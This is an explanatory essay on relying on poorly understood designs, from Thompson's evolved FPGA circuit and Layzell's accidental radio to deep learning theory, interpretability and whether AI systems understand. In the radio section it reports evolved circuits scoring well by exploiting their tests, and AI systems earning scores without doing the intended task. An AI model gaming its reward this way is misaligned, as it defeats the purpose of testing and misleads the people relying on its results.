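Popular accounts make the circuit sound more fragile and mysterious than Thompson's measurements suggest. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says the circuit had 37 working cells and that disabling any one of five unconnected cells left it unable to tell the tones apart. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a circuit that worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions. Thompson found that most of the unconnected cells had a small effect. He also found that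 temperature shifted the frequencies at which the output changed, so errors appeared gradually. An ordinary digital circuit usually behaves the same at every temperature up to its limit and then fails abruptly.

### The analysis of 1999

Three years later Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, published a much fuller analysis. They measured the circuit's power consumption, routed internal signals to a pin where they could watch them, simulated the circuit, and rebuilt it from separate small chips. They also examined the circuit's ancestors from the saved generations.

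They drew the 32 cells as an ordinary logic diagram, which fell into three parts, A, B and C. All three contained loops, in which a gate's output eventually comes back to its own input, so signals can circulate. A high input stopped this. An OR gate, for instance, gives a 1 whenever any of its inputs is 1, so a steady 1 from outside fixes its output. Gates of this kind broke every loop in A and B, and all the gates in those parts settled within about 20 billionths of a second. Part C, which supplied the output, held its last value.

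The output changed only immediately after the input went from high to low, and the decision took 0.2 microseconds. The input stayed high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in each cycle of the 10 kHz tone. So the circuit responded correctly to how long the input had been high, even though its gates had all been inactive for nearly all of that time.

Thompson and Layzell called this astonishing and tried hard to prove themselves wrong. Power consumption fell to its resting level while the input was high. They designed a detector from two spare cells to check for very short circulating pulses, and it detected none. Neither the simulation nor the copy made from separate chips distinguished the tones, so the timing depended on some property of the original chip that a logic diagram does not show.

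The circuit's ancestors supported the same conclusion. The earliest one that responded to frequency oscillated rapidly after each high pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the same rate. Yet the two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

The best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged while the input was high, leaving part A in a slightly different state after a long pulse than after a short one. Thompson and Layzell could not confirm this, though they ruled out several other explanations, including heat from the circuit itself.

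The engineers could explain what happened when the input went low. Part A began to oscillate in one of two ways, and B and C turned the difference into a steady high or low output. A simulation reproduced this stage well. The stage depended on the exact delays along the connections from A to B and C, and all of the puzzling unconnected cells lay on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip. The cells were probably fine-tuning the delays, a less exotic role than popular accounts give them. The engineers still could not explain how the chip registered the length of a pulse.

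### Confidence from a partial explanation

Thompson and Layzell had a practical reason to keep analysing the circuit. Even a simple circuit with loops can run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour because of its own internal dynamics. Thompson tested each candidate for only five seconds. If a circuit went wrong once a day on average, a test that short would catch the fault about once in 17,000 tries.

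The logic diagram largely removed this worry. All the gates settle into a fixed state each time the input goes high, which happens a thousand times a second with a 1 kHz tone. No complicated pattern of activity can therefore survive from one cycle to the next and slowly build up. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term faults of this kind were highly unlikely.

The engineers could work out what would happen if the circuit ran for a year instead of five seconds without knowing how the chip registered the length of a pulse, because the gates would settle in every cycle however it did so. Pharmacologists can likewise predict modafinil's effect on contraceptives from partial knowledge. To rely on an artifact in a particular way, a person needs to understand the parts of its mechanism that affect that use, and these may be the easier parts to understand.

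The reset also makes a track record more informative. If each cycle starts afresh, an hour of correct behaviour at 1 kHz amounts to about 3.6 million separate successes, although all of them come from one chip at one temperature. Without the reset, the same hour might be one long run that had not yet gone wrong.

Some other questions depended on the unexplained part. Transistors age, and if the timing depends on stray charge, ageing might change how quickly the charge leaks away. Thompson and Layzell also could not predict which other chips the circuit would work on, so they had to rely on tests. But an engineer with only partial knowledge of a circuit can often tell how it is likely to fail and build in a simple monitor that resets it when it does.

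### An oscillator that was a radio

Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, complained that test equipment could reach only a small region of an ordinary FPGA. He built a circuit board on which a computer could connect plug-in components in any combination through electronic switches. In one experiment he gave a genetic algorithm ten transistors and the task of producing a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily. He provided no capacitors, which designers normally use to set an oscillator's rate.

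Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that 10 of 20 runs succeeded, producing a frequency within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating steadily. They were picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

The scoring rule made this possible. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so Layzell had to give some credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. The computer sampled each output for only two thousandths of a second, and the stray signals were steady enough for that long to earn a good score. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Layzell as reacting with "a mixture of respect and humor". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of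 surprising solutions from more recent AI research. In several of them, a system earned its score without doing the intended task.

Circuits that did oscillate had strange dependencies too. In some earlier experiments, a circuit stopped when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to watch it, because current had been flowing to earth through the instrument. Other circuits worked until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. With the iron on or off, one of these would restart when the computer reloaded it, but only if the switches closed in the original order. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent.

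The oscilloscope had been connected during every test, so it was as much an operating condition as the temperature, though nobody would have listed it. The ironmasters had overlooked the effect of puddling in the same way. But Layzell could check his suspicion by simulating the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

### More chips and more temperatures

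If a circuit comes to depend on whatever stays constant during its tests, one remedy is to vary more of the test conditions. In 1996 Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later built a smaller version, which he called the Evolvatron (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021, *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*). He evolved the final population from the tone experiment further on five chips, each held at a different extreme of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) wrote that practically useful circuits of this radically unconventional kind were "in sight".

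This method can make a circuit reliable over a wider range of conditions without anyone learning how it works. But it covers only the conditions that someone thinks to vary, and few people would have thought of the soldering iron. Testing on a sample of inputs can also fail. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, which has 64 possible inputs. They tested candidates on only some of these and never got a circuit that handled the rest correctly, even when they drew a new random selection in every generation.

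Conventional designers get the same breadth by following rules. The manufacturer guarantees that a chip's gates will behave as logic gates within stated limits of temperature and voltage. If a designer follows the timing rules, the design should work on every chip of that type, including chips nobody has tested it on.

Thompson's line of research stalled soon afterwards, when Xilinx stopped making the chip he used. Manufacturers didn't disclose what the configuration bits in their newer chips meant, so researchers could no longer evolve circuits bit by bit. They could do so again after outsiders worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

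Whitley and colleagues compared a hand-designed circuit with an evolved one. They loaded a hand-designed oscillator with no clock into four chips of the same model, and it ran on all of them at between 9.37 and 9.91 million cycles a second, a spread of about 6 percent. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It gave no output on two of these and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C greatly raised the frequency and then stopped the circuit, which recovered when the chip cooled. So both circuits were sensitive to small differences between chips, but only the evolved one needed a particular chip to work.

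The next year, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a new version of Thompson's experiment, in which a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40. *Evolution in Materio* describes a related experiment that used a physical material in place of a chip. The search for settings that would make the material distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Thompson's result was therefore not unique to one chip, although his circuit depended partly on the peculiarities of the chip it evolved on.

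### Amplifiers with layouts that engineers cannot read

Engineers now use similar searches to design radio hardware that could be sold. A power amplifier strengthens a signal before it reaches the aerial. Its performance depends heavily on the shapes of the metal paths around its transistors, because at high frequencies a bend or gap in the metal changes how the signal travels. Designers usually combine a few standard shapes whose effects they know.

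*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes another way to find a layout. The design area is a square about 27 millimetres across, divided into a 15 by 15 grid of cells, each with or without metal. There are 2²²⁵ possible patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would affect a signal, using about 75,000 layouts that they expanded to 600,000 examples. The network takes less than a thousandth of a second per pattern. A genetic algorithm then searches for a pattern that meets the specification, using the network to score candidates.

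The winning pattern looks more like a crossword grid than a circuit. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes a prototype made this way. Its measured output was 44 dBm, or about 25 watts, and varied by only about 7 percent either way across the prototype's frequency range.

Others have put such designs on chips that work at much higher frequencies. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on a newer design method, cites a silicon-germanium amplifier from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton. From 30 to 94 GHz, the amplifier's maximum power stays at or above half its peak value. The group has since presented amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz. Sengupta has said that humans cannot really understand the designs' shapes, which can work better than conventional ones.

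These layouts are opaque in a different way from Thompson's circuit. No simulation of his circuit could tell the tones apart, because the timing depended on something the simulation left out. With a metal pattern, engineers can use the equations of electromagnetism to calculate its effect on a signal before they make it, and to work out what removing one square would do. A factory can copy the pattern closely, so there is much less reason to expect a second amplifier to fail where the first one worked.

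The engineers lack a short account of why this pattern works that would let them predict the effect of a change without redoing the whole calculation. By the stricter standard in *The Pragmatic Turn*, which does not count rerunning a model as understanding it, they do not understand the layout. But a calculation from established physics is better grounded than an observation of a black box, and it may be all the understanding someone needs to decide whether to use the amplifier. It would be less useful to a designer who wanted an idea to apply to the next amplifier, and who would probably have to run the search again.

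## How much of deep learning was explained only after it worked?

The makers of a neural network can inspect it more closely than Thompson could inspect his evolved circuit. They choose its architecture, which is the number of layers and the way they connect. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function. The makers also write the training rule. After each batch of examples, a computer calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers were, and adjusts every weight w:

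w ← w − η × (slope of the loss as w changes)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent. They can record every weight at every step, or change one weight and run the network again. But they cannot fully explain why training finds weights that also work on new examples, or say what most of the weights in a large network do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to complexity, since nothing about the process is hidden.

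Gradient descent is less blind than the search that produced Thompson's circuit, because it uses the slope of the error to determine which way to move each weight. Selective retention happened earlier, when researchers used scores on standard tests to choose which architectures and training methods to keep.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In his speech, he said the field had become alchemy. Alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy and glassmaking, he said, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but people were starting to use machine learning in health care and public debate.

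*An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), by Rahimi and his co-speaker Benjamin Recht, sets out the argument more carefully. Engineers adjust networks until gradient descent can train them, so the networks they end up with suit gradient descent. A method that reduces the loss better can then give worse results on new examples. In two of the talk's examples, merely changing the order in which a computer added up the same numbers led training to a very different solution. A third example was an ordinary software bug in which rounding changed a setting from 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero.

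Rahimi and Recht said they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult. They wanted controlled experiments like those in physics, more than mathematical theory, and did not want anyone to stop inventing. MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) quotes a harsher critic, François Chollet of Google, who complained that researchers relied on "folklore and magic spells".

Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Facebook since 2013, replied the day after the talk, according to Synced (2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane and the computer as examples. He said that theorists left to themselves study simple things, and take up a complicated one only once it has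 become useful.

LeCun also argued that Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well, because no one could prove that training would reach a good solution. They had turned to methods that had better guarantees but worked less well. LeCun compared this to looking under a street light for keys that you know you dropped elsewhere. He agreed that the field needed more understanding, and told Rahimi to help provide it.

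Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, said that a colleague had already given him the same advice as LeCun, and that the job was too big for a small group. He thought the main problem was teaching. Experienced researchers had built their intuitions over many experiments, but their work looked like magic to newcomers. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that experienced researchers could use to pass on what they knew.

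LeCun's account of the history fits duralumin and many of the other older cases, and Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* points out that people built ships for millennia before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid flow. VentureBeat quotes Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, as objecting that earlier engineering of this kind rested on natural science. Duralumin hardly did, since Wilm discovered the hardening by accident. But the new alloys that followed Merica's theory support Rahimi's view that the explanation is worth looking for. Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less about what the field lacked than about whether saying so in public would do harm.

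### Batch normalization

One of Rahimi's targets was batch normalization, a method that nearly everyone used and, he said, no one understood. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, had introduced it at Google two years earlier. Training usually handles examples in small batches. For each number that a layer computes, batch normalization takes the m values x₁ to xₘ that the number has across the batch, and rescales them:

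μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ)/m

σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²)/m

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The first three lines rescale the values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. If the values in a batch of four are 2, 4, 6 and 8, then μ is 5, σ² is 5, and the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training also sets γ and β, which can stretch and shift the rescaled values, or undo the rescaling if that works best. After training, fixed averages replace μ and σ², so the network's output for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

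With this method, an image-recognition network reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. A group of such networks working together reduced the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to 4.8 percent, lower than that of human raters. An answer counted as an error if the right label was not among the top five guesses.

Ioffe and Szegedy said their method sped up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", their term for the change in the range and average of a layer's inputs during training. These inputs come from earlier layers, which change at every training step, so later layers have to keep adapting. Rahimi asked in his speech for an experiment or a proof to support this explanation.

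Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, and it failed. As Lin's team had done with cancer drugs, they removed the supposed cause, in this case the stability of the inputs to later layers. After each batch normalization layer, they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one without it.

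They also measured the shift by comparing the slopes for each layer before and after the earlier layers had changed. If the 2015 explanation were right, the two sets of slopes should have been more alike with batch normalization, but they were often less alike. In a 25-layer network that contained only multiplication and addition, they were nearly the same without batch normalization and almost unrelated with it. The team devised this measure of shift, so a defender of the old explanation could propose another, but the noise experiment does not depend on it.

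Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization smooths the loss. If the loss is pictured as the height of the ground at each setting of the weights, training moves downhill. On rough ground the slope can change a lot over a short distance, so the steps have to be small. With batch normalization the slope changed far less along the path, by a factor of almost 100 in one comparison, and training could take bigger steps. The team proved that this smoothing occurs under certain conditions. They also tested other ways of rescaling the values, which shifted the inputs more than no rescaling did but smoothed the loss to a similar degree and worked about as well as batch normalization. These results favour smoothness over stable inputs as the explanation, though smoothness could still be a side effect of the actual cause.

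Other explanations followed. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) credits the method with separating the length of a layer's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another explanation, for networks in which signals can skip blocks of layers. Early in training, batch normalization gives most blocks little influence, so a deep network behaves like a shallow one, which is easier to train. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a proof that supports the smoothing explanation in certain situations. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) describes experiments to separate the effect of the rescaling from that of γ and β. These explanations are compatible, and several may be partly right.

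Engineers kept using batch normalization and developed variants of it. Most large language models use one that rescales values within each example instead of across a batch. In 2025 a group that included LeCun replaced normalization layers with a simple S-shaped function, which calculates no averages, and got similar or slightly better results in most of their tests. So it is still unclear which part of normalization a network needs.

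### Networks that can memorize noise

A network has to generalize, which means giving the right answers on new examples as well as on its training examples. Statisticians had long taught that a model with too much freedom will overfit, matching accidents in its training data that don't recur. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much freedom successful networks have. The researchers included Recht and Moritz Hardt, the colleague who had told Rahimi to fix the problem himself.

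They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained the networks first with the true labels, then again with a random label for every picture. The figures below come from runs without weight decay or added variations of the pictures, two common ways to discourage overfitting.

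| Network | Number of weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Learning them took only slightly longer than learning the true labels and required no changes to the training settings. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2 percent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit pictures made of pure noise. With the true labels, the usual protections against overfitting raised the Inception network's test accuracy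 only modestly, from 85.75 to 89.05 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n examples, each described by d numbers. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table had.

In classical theory, the guarantee on a model's error depends on the class it belongs to, meaning all the models that training might have produced. One measure of a class is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way using two labels. For straight lines on a flat surface it is three, since lines can divide three points in every possible way if the points are not all on one line, but cannot do this for any four. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples, training error is probably close to the error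 on new examples. If the class can match any labels, the theory gives no guarantee. By the same likelihood-ratio reasoning as before, a network that would have fitted the training labels whether or not there was a pattern gives no evidence of one by fitting them.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the experiment did not contradict the theory. A class that is too rich for a guarantee may still contain a good model, and training may still find it. The theory did not explain why training so often found one. They also show why a tighter guarantee of the old kind would not help when data are noisy. If 10 percent of labels are unpredictable, even the best possible model will be wrong on 10 percent of new examples. A network with no training errors must then have a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error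 and its error on new examples, however much data it was trained on. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation more than five years after the experiment.

### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that very large models could do better than models of moderate size. As they made a model bigger, its error on new examples first fell and then rose, which matched the textbook account. The error peaked at about the size where the model could just fit all its training data, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this double descent.

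A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose a statistician fits 100 noisy measurements using a formula with p adjustable weights and random, independent inputs. If many settings fit the data perfectly, she chooses the one with the smallest weights. The noise adds an error to her predictions equal to the noise variance multiplied by p/(99 − p) when p is below 99, and by 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

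| Weights | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With exactly 100 weights, only one setting passes through all 100 points, and it usually needs extreme weights to fit the noise in every point. With 1,000 weights, infinitely many settings do, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across all 1,000. The table leaves out the error from missing part of the true pattern, which can grow as weights are added, so a bigger model is not always better. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also notes that researchers have found curves with more than two descents.

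### Wilson's case that it is less mysterious

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that people should not have been so surprised. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, and it occurs in simple models too. Much older kinds of model can also fit random labels and still generalize from real ones. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰ and a larger penalty on each higher power. It gives a straight line when the data lie on one, but uses the higher powers to fit pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but is biased toward simple solutions when they fit the data.

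He also says that a theory able to explain this had existed for decades. It judges the particular model that training produced, not everything training might have produced. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and P is a weight that the researcher gave the model before seeing the data. If she gives more weight to models that compress into smaller files, a file of C bits makes ln(1/P) roughly 0.69C.

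This bound distinguishes the two cases in Zhang's experiment. With 50,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, it guarantees an error below about 24 percent for a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes. A network that has memorized random labels cannot be compressed that far, because anyone with the pictures could use it to recover all 50,000 labels, which take about 166,000 bits to store. The bound then rises to about 107 percent and guarantees nothing. The bound requires compression for real labels too. With each weight stored at the usual 32 bits, the small Inception network gives a bound of about 1,900 percent. Wilson cites a calculation that put the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights below 16.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

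Sterkenburg and colleagues think that explanations based on the simplicity of a single model are incomplete, because no theorem they know of connects such simplicity with good generalization. They also doubt that it is a definite property at all, since a description that is short in one code may be long in another. The formula sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, yet the class of such curves has an infinite VC dimension.

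Wilson's bound applies to single models, so their complaint seems too strong. They could reply that the bound works only because there are few short files, which is again a fact about a class. The bound holds for any code the researcher fixes in advance, but it is useful only if training tends to find models that are short in that code, and it does not explain why training does so.

Researchers also disagree about how much gradient descent matters for finding good solutions. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for simple linear models, gradient descent by itself converges to the solution with small weights. Wilson doubts that it matters much, since other researchers got competitive results by drawing weights at random until they found a set that fitted the training data. He thinks good solutions greatly outnumber bad ones in large networks. But he calls it an open question why larger networks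 seem more strongly biased toward compressible solutions, and he thinks other features of deep learning are still poorly understood, such as how well one kind of network handles very different problems.

### Toward a theory

More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, Simon and 13 co-authors wrote that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". They still expect a theory that resembles physics, which they call learning mechanics, and point to several places where theory already makes accurate predictions.

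One partly explained result concerns the size of the training steps. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½λw², where w is a weight and λ is the curvature. The slope is λw, so each step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots and lands further from the lowest point. When real networks are trained on all their data at once, their largest curvature rises until it reaches about 2/η, then stays close to that value. Theorists can explain why it stops there. Overshooting pushes the weights towards regions of lower curvature, and the theorists' equations closely match the path the weights take. They have explained why the curvature rises only in simplified networks.

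Theory has also made large networks cheaper to tune. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a huge model is expensive. By studying networks of infinite width, theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same as the width grows. Engineers can now find that setting on a small model and use it on a large one. The mathematics does not fully explain why this works so well at the finite widths engineers use.

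### What scaling laws predict

The most useful regularities in deep learning came from measurement. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. With plenty of data and training,

L = (N₀/N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and N₀ is a constant. Ten times as many weights therefore lower the loss by about 16 percent. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and of computing. Companies use them to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2023 OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

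Like the rule that linked anaesthetics to olive oil, a scaling law lets us answer what-if questions without giving a mechanism. Simon and colleagues say that no one knows why the loss follows such a curve or what sets the exponent. Some theorists attribute the curve to the structure of the data, for instance because a model learns common patterns early and rare ones late. Others think the architecture and training method matter too. A good test of a theory would be to predict the exponent before training any models, which no theory can yet do reliably in realistic settings.

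The laws predict a model's average loss over all the words in a text, and that average alone does not show whether the model will be able to write a working program. A curve fitted to one family of models also may not hold for another, because the exponents can depend on how engineers build and train the models.

### Tracing what a network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do. It has gone furthest with small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. They found that it turned each number into positions on several circles, using sines and cosines, and combined them with formulas from school trigonometry such as

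cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Removing the parts of the calculation that did not fit this account did not make the network's answers worse. The network had first memorized its training examples and later switched to the general method.

For language models, researchers have mostly explained one behaviour at a time. In 2022 a group studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information between words, the group identified 26 that together detect which name appears twice and make the other more likely. With the other heads switched off, these 26 kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Later researchers found that such results depend a good deal on how the experimenter switches off the other heads, so the figure is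 less exact than it looks.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the output changed to "Sacramento". They had predicted this result before making the change, which is strong evidence that they had found a real step in the calculation.

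They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the calculation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. They traced the steps in a simplified stand-in for the model. In tests on a smaller model, the stand-in's next word matched the model's only about half the time.

Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. It depends on people's judgement of what a part of a network seems to represent, and researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic explanation. Some still hope to explain whole networks, while others want to know only enough to change a particular behaviour.

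## Does good performance show that an AI system itself understands?

Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California to check whether they understood the model. The result also bears on whether the model itself understands states and their capitals. Unlike a pocket calculator, which answers only one kind of question, language models answer what-if questions about physics, law and medicine. People usually show that they understand something by answering such questions.

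Philosophers disagree about whether any amount of good performance could amount to understanding. Experimenters mostly ask the narrower question of whether a system's right answers come from a grasp of the subject or from shortcuts that will fail when the questions change.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for an idea he found in the work of both Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection produced wings, although nothing in the process understood flight. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people who calculated for a living and had to know arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could do the same work in steps so simple that it did not need to know what a number was.

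Dennett thought comprehension was an effect of having many competences. He told Big Think that people wrongly treat it as the source of competence, and so look down on rote learning and drill. On his view, a machine that does one thing well may comprehend nothing, but it would need only more competences to comprehend, with no extra ingredient. His phrase "competence without comprehension" therefore doesn't mean that machines will never understand, though it can sound that way.

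### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980 that no improvement in a computer's performance would show that it understands. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters that the rules specify. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so it does not understand Chinese either.

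Searle was arguing against "strong AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His argument rests on a distinction between syntax, the rules for handling symbols, and semantics, what the symbols mean. He held that syntax alone can never produce semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he also concluded more broadly that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

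The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. The whole system, including the rule book and his notes, might understand Chinese even if he does not, just as a person understands English though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not know what the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say this begs the question, because the memorized system might understand things that the English-speaking Searle does not.

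Others suggested putting the computer in a robot, so that cameras and arms would connect its symbols to real objects. Searle replied that the cameras would only send in more symbols. He gave a similar answer to people who proposed a program that copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Others pointed out that we judge whether other people understand by how they behave, and asked why machines should face a harder test. Searle said the issue was what understanding is, not how anyone detects it.

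If Searle is right, a system can lack understanding and still answer every question correctly, including what-if questions, as the room in his thought experiment does. His argument therefore predicts no mistakes, and no test of performance could settle whether a system understands. Whether an AI system will cope with a new problem is a separate question.

### Understanding as performance

Searle was arguing against functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. A simpler view is that understanding is just performing correctly across a broad enough range of tasks. The philosopher Ned Block objected to views of this kind by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass any test of that length by looking up the answers,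 and few people would say it understood them.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, about as many as the atoms in the observable universe. A real system that answers a wide range of new questions must therefore work out its answers from something much more compact. So a broad range of correct answers is good evidence of structure inside the system, even if it does not define understanding. Such answers are weaker evidence that the structure matches the subject.

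### Exams made for people

Examiners ask a few questions and infer that a student could answer many more. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for people because human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

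They state the condition formally. An interpretation f of a concept marks each possible example or definition x as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

So anyone whose interpretation is in F and who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the whole concept right. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about a concept, and people can misunderstand it in only two ways. Two well-chosen questions could rule out both mistakes. But a machine that might misunderstand the concept in any way could answer those two questions correctly and still answer the other eight in any of 2⁸ = 256 ways, only one of which is fully correct.

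Examiners know roughly how often people pass a test without understanding, but they cannot assume the same rate for a machine. A pass can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence of understanding for a machine than for a person.

### Models that could define but not use

Mancoridis and colleagues say a system has "potemkin understanding" if it passes the keystone questions but still misunderstands the concept. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone question was to define the concept, and the models did so correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

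| Model | First released | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
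| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
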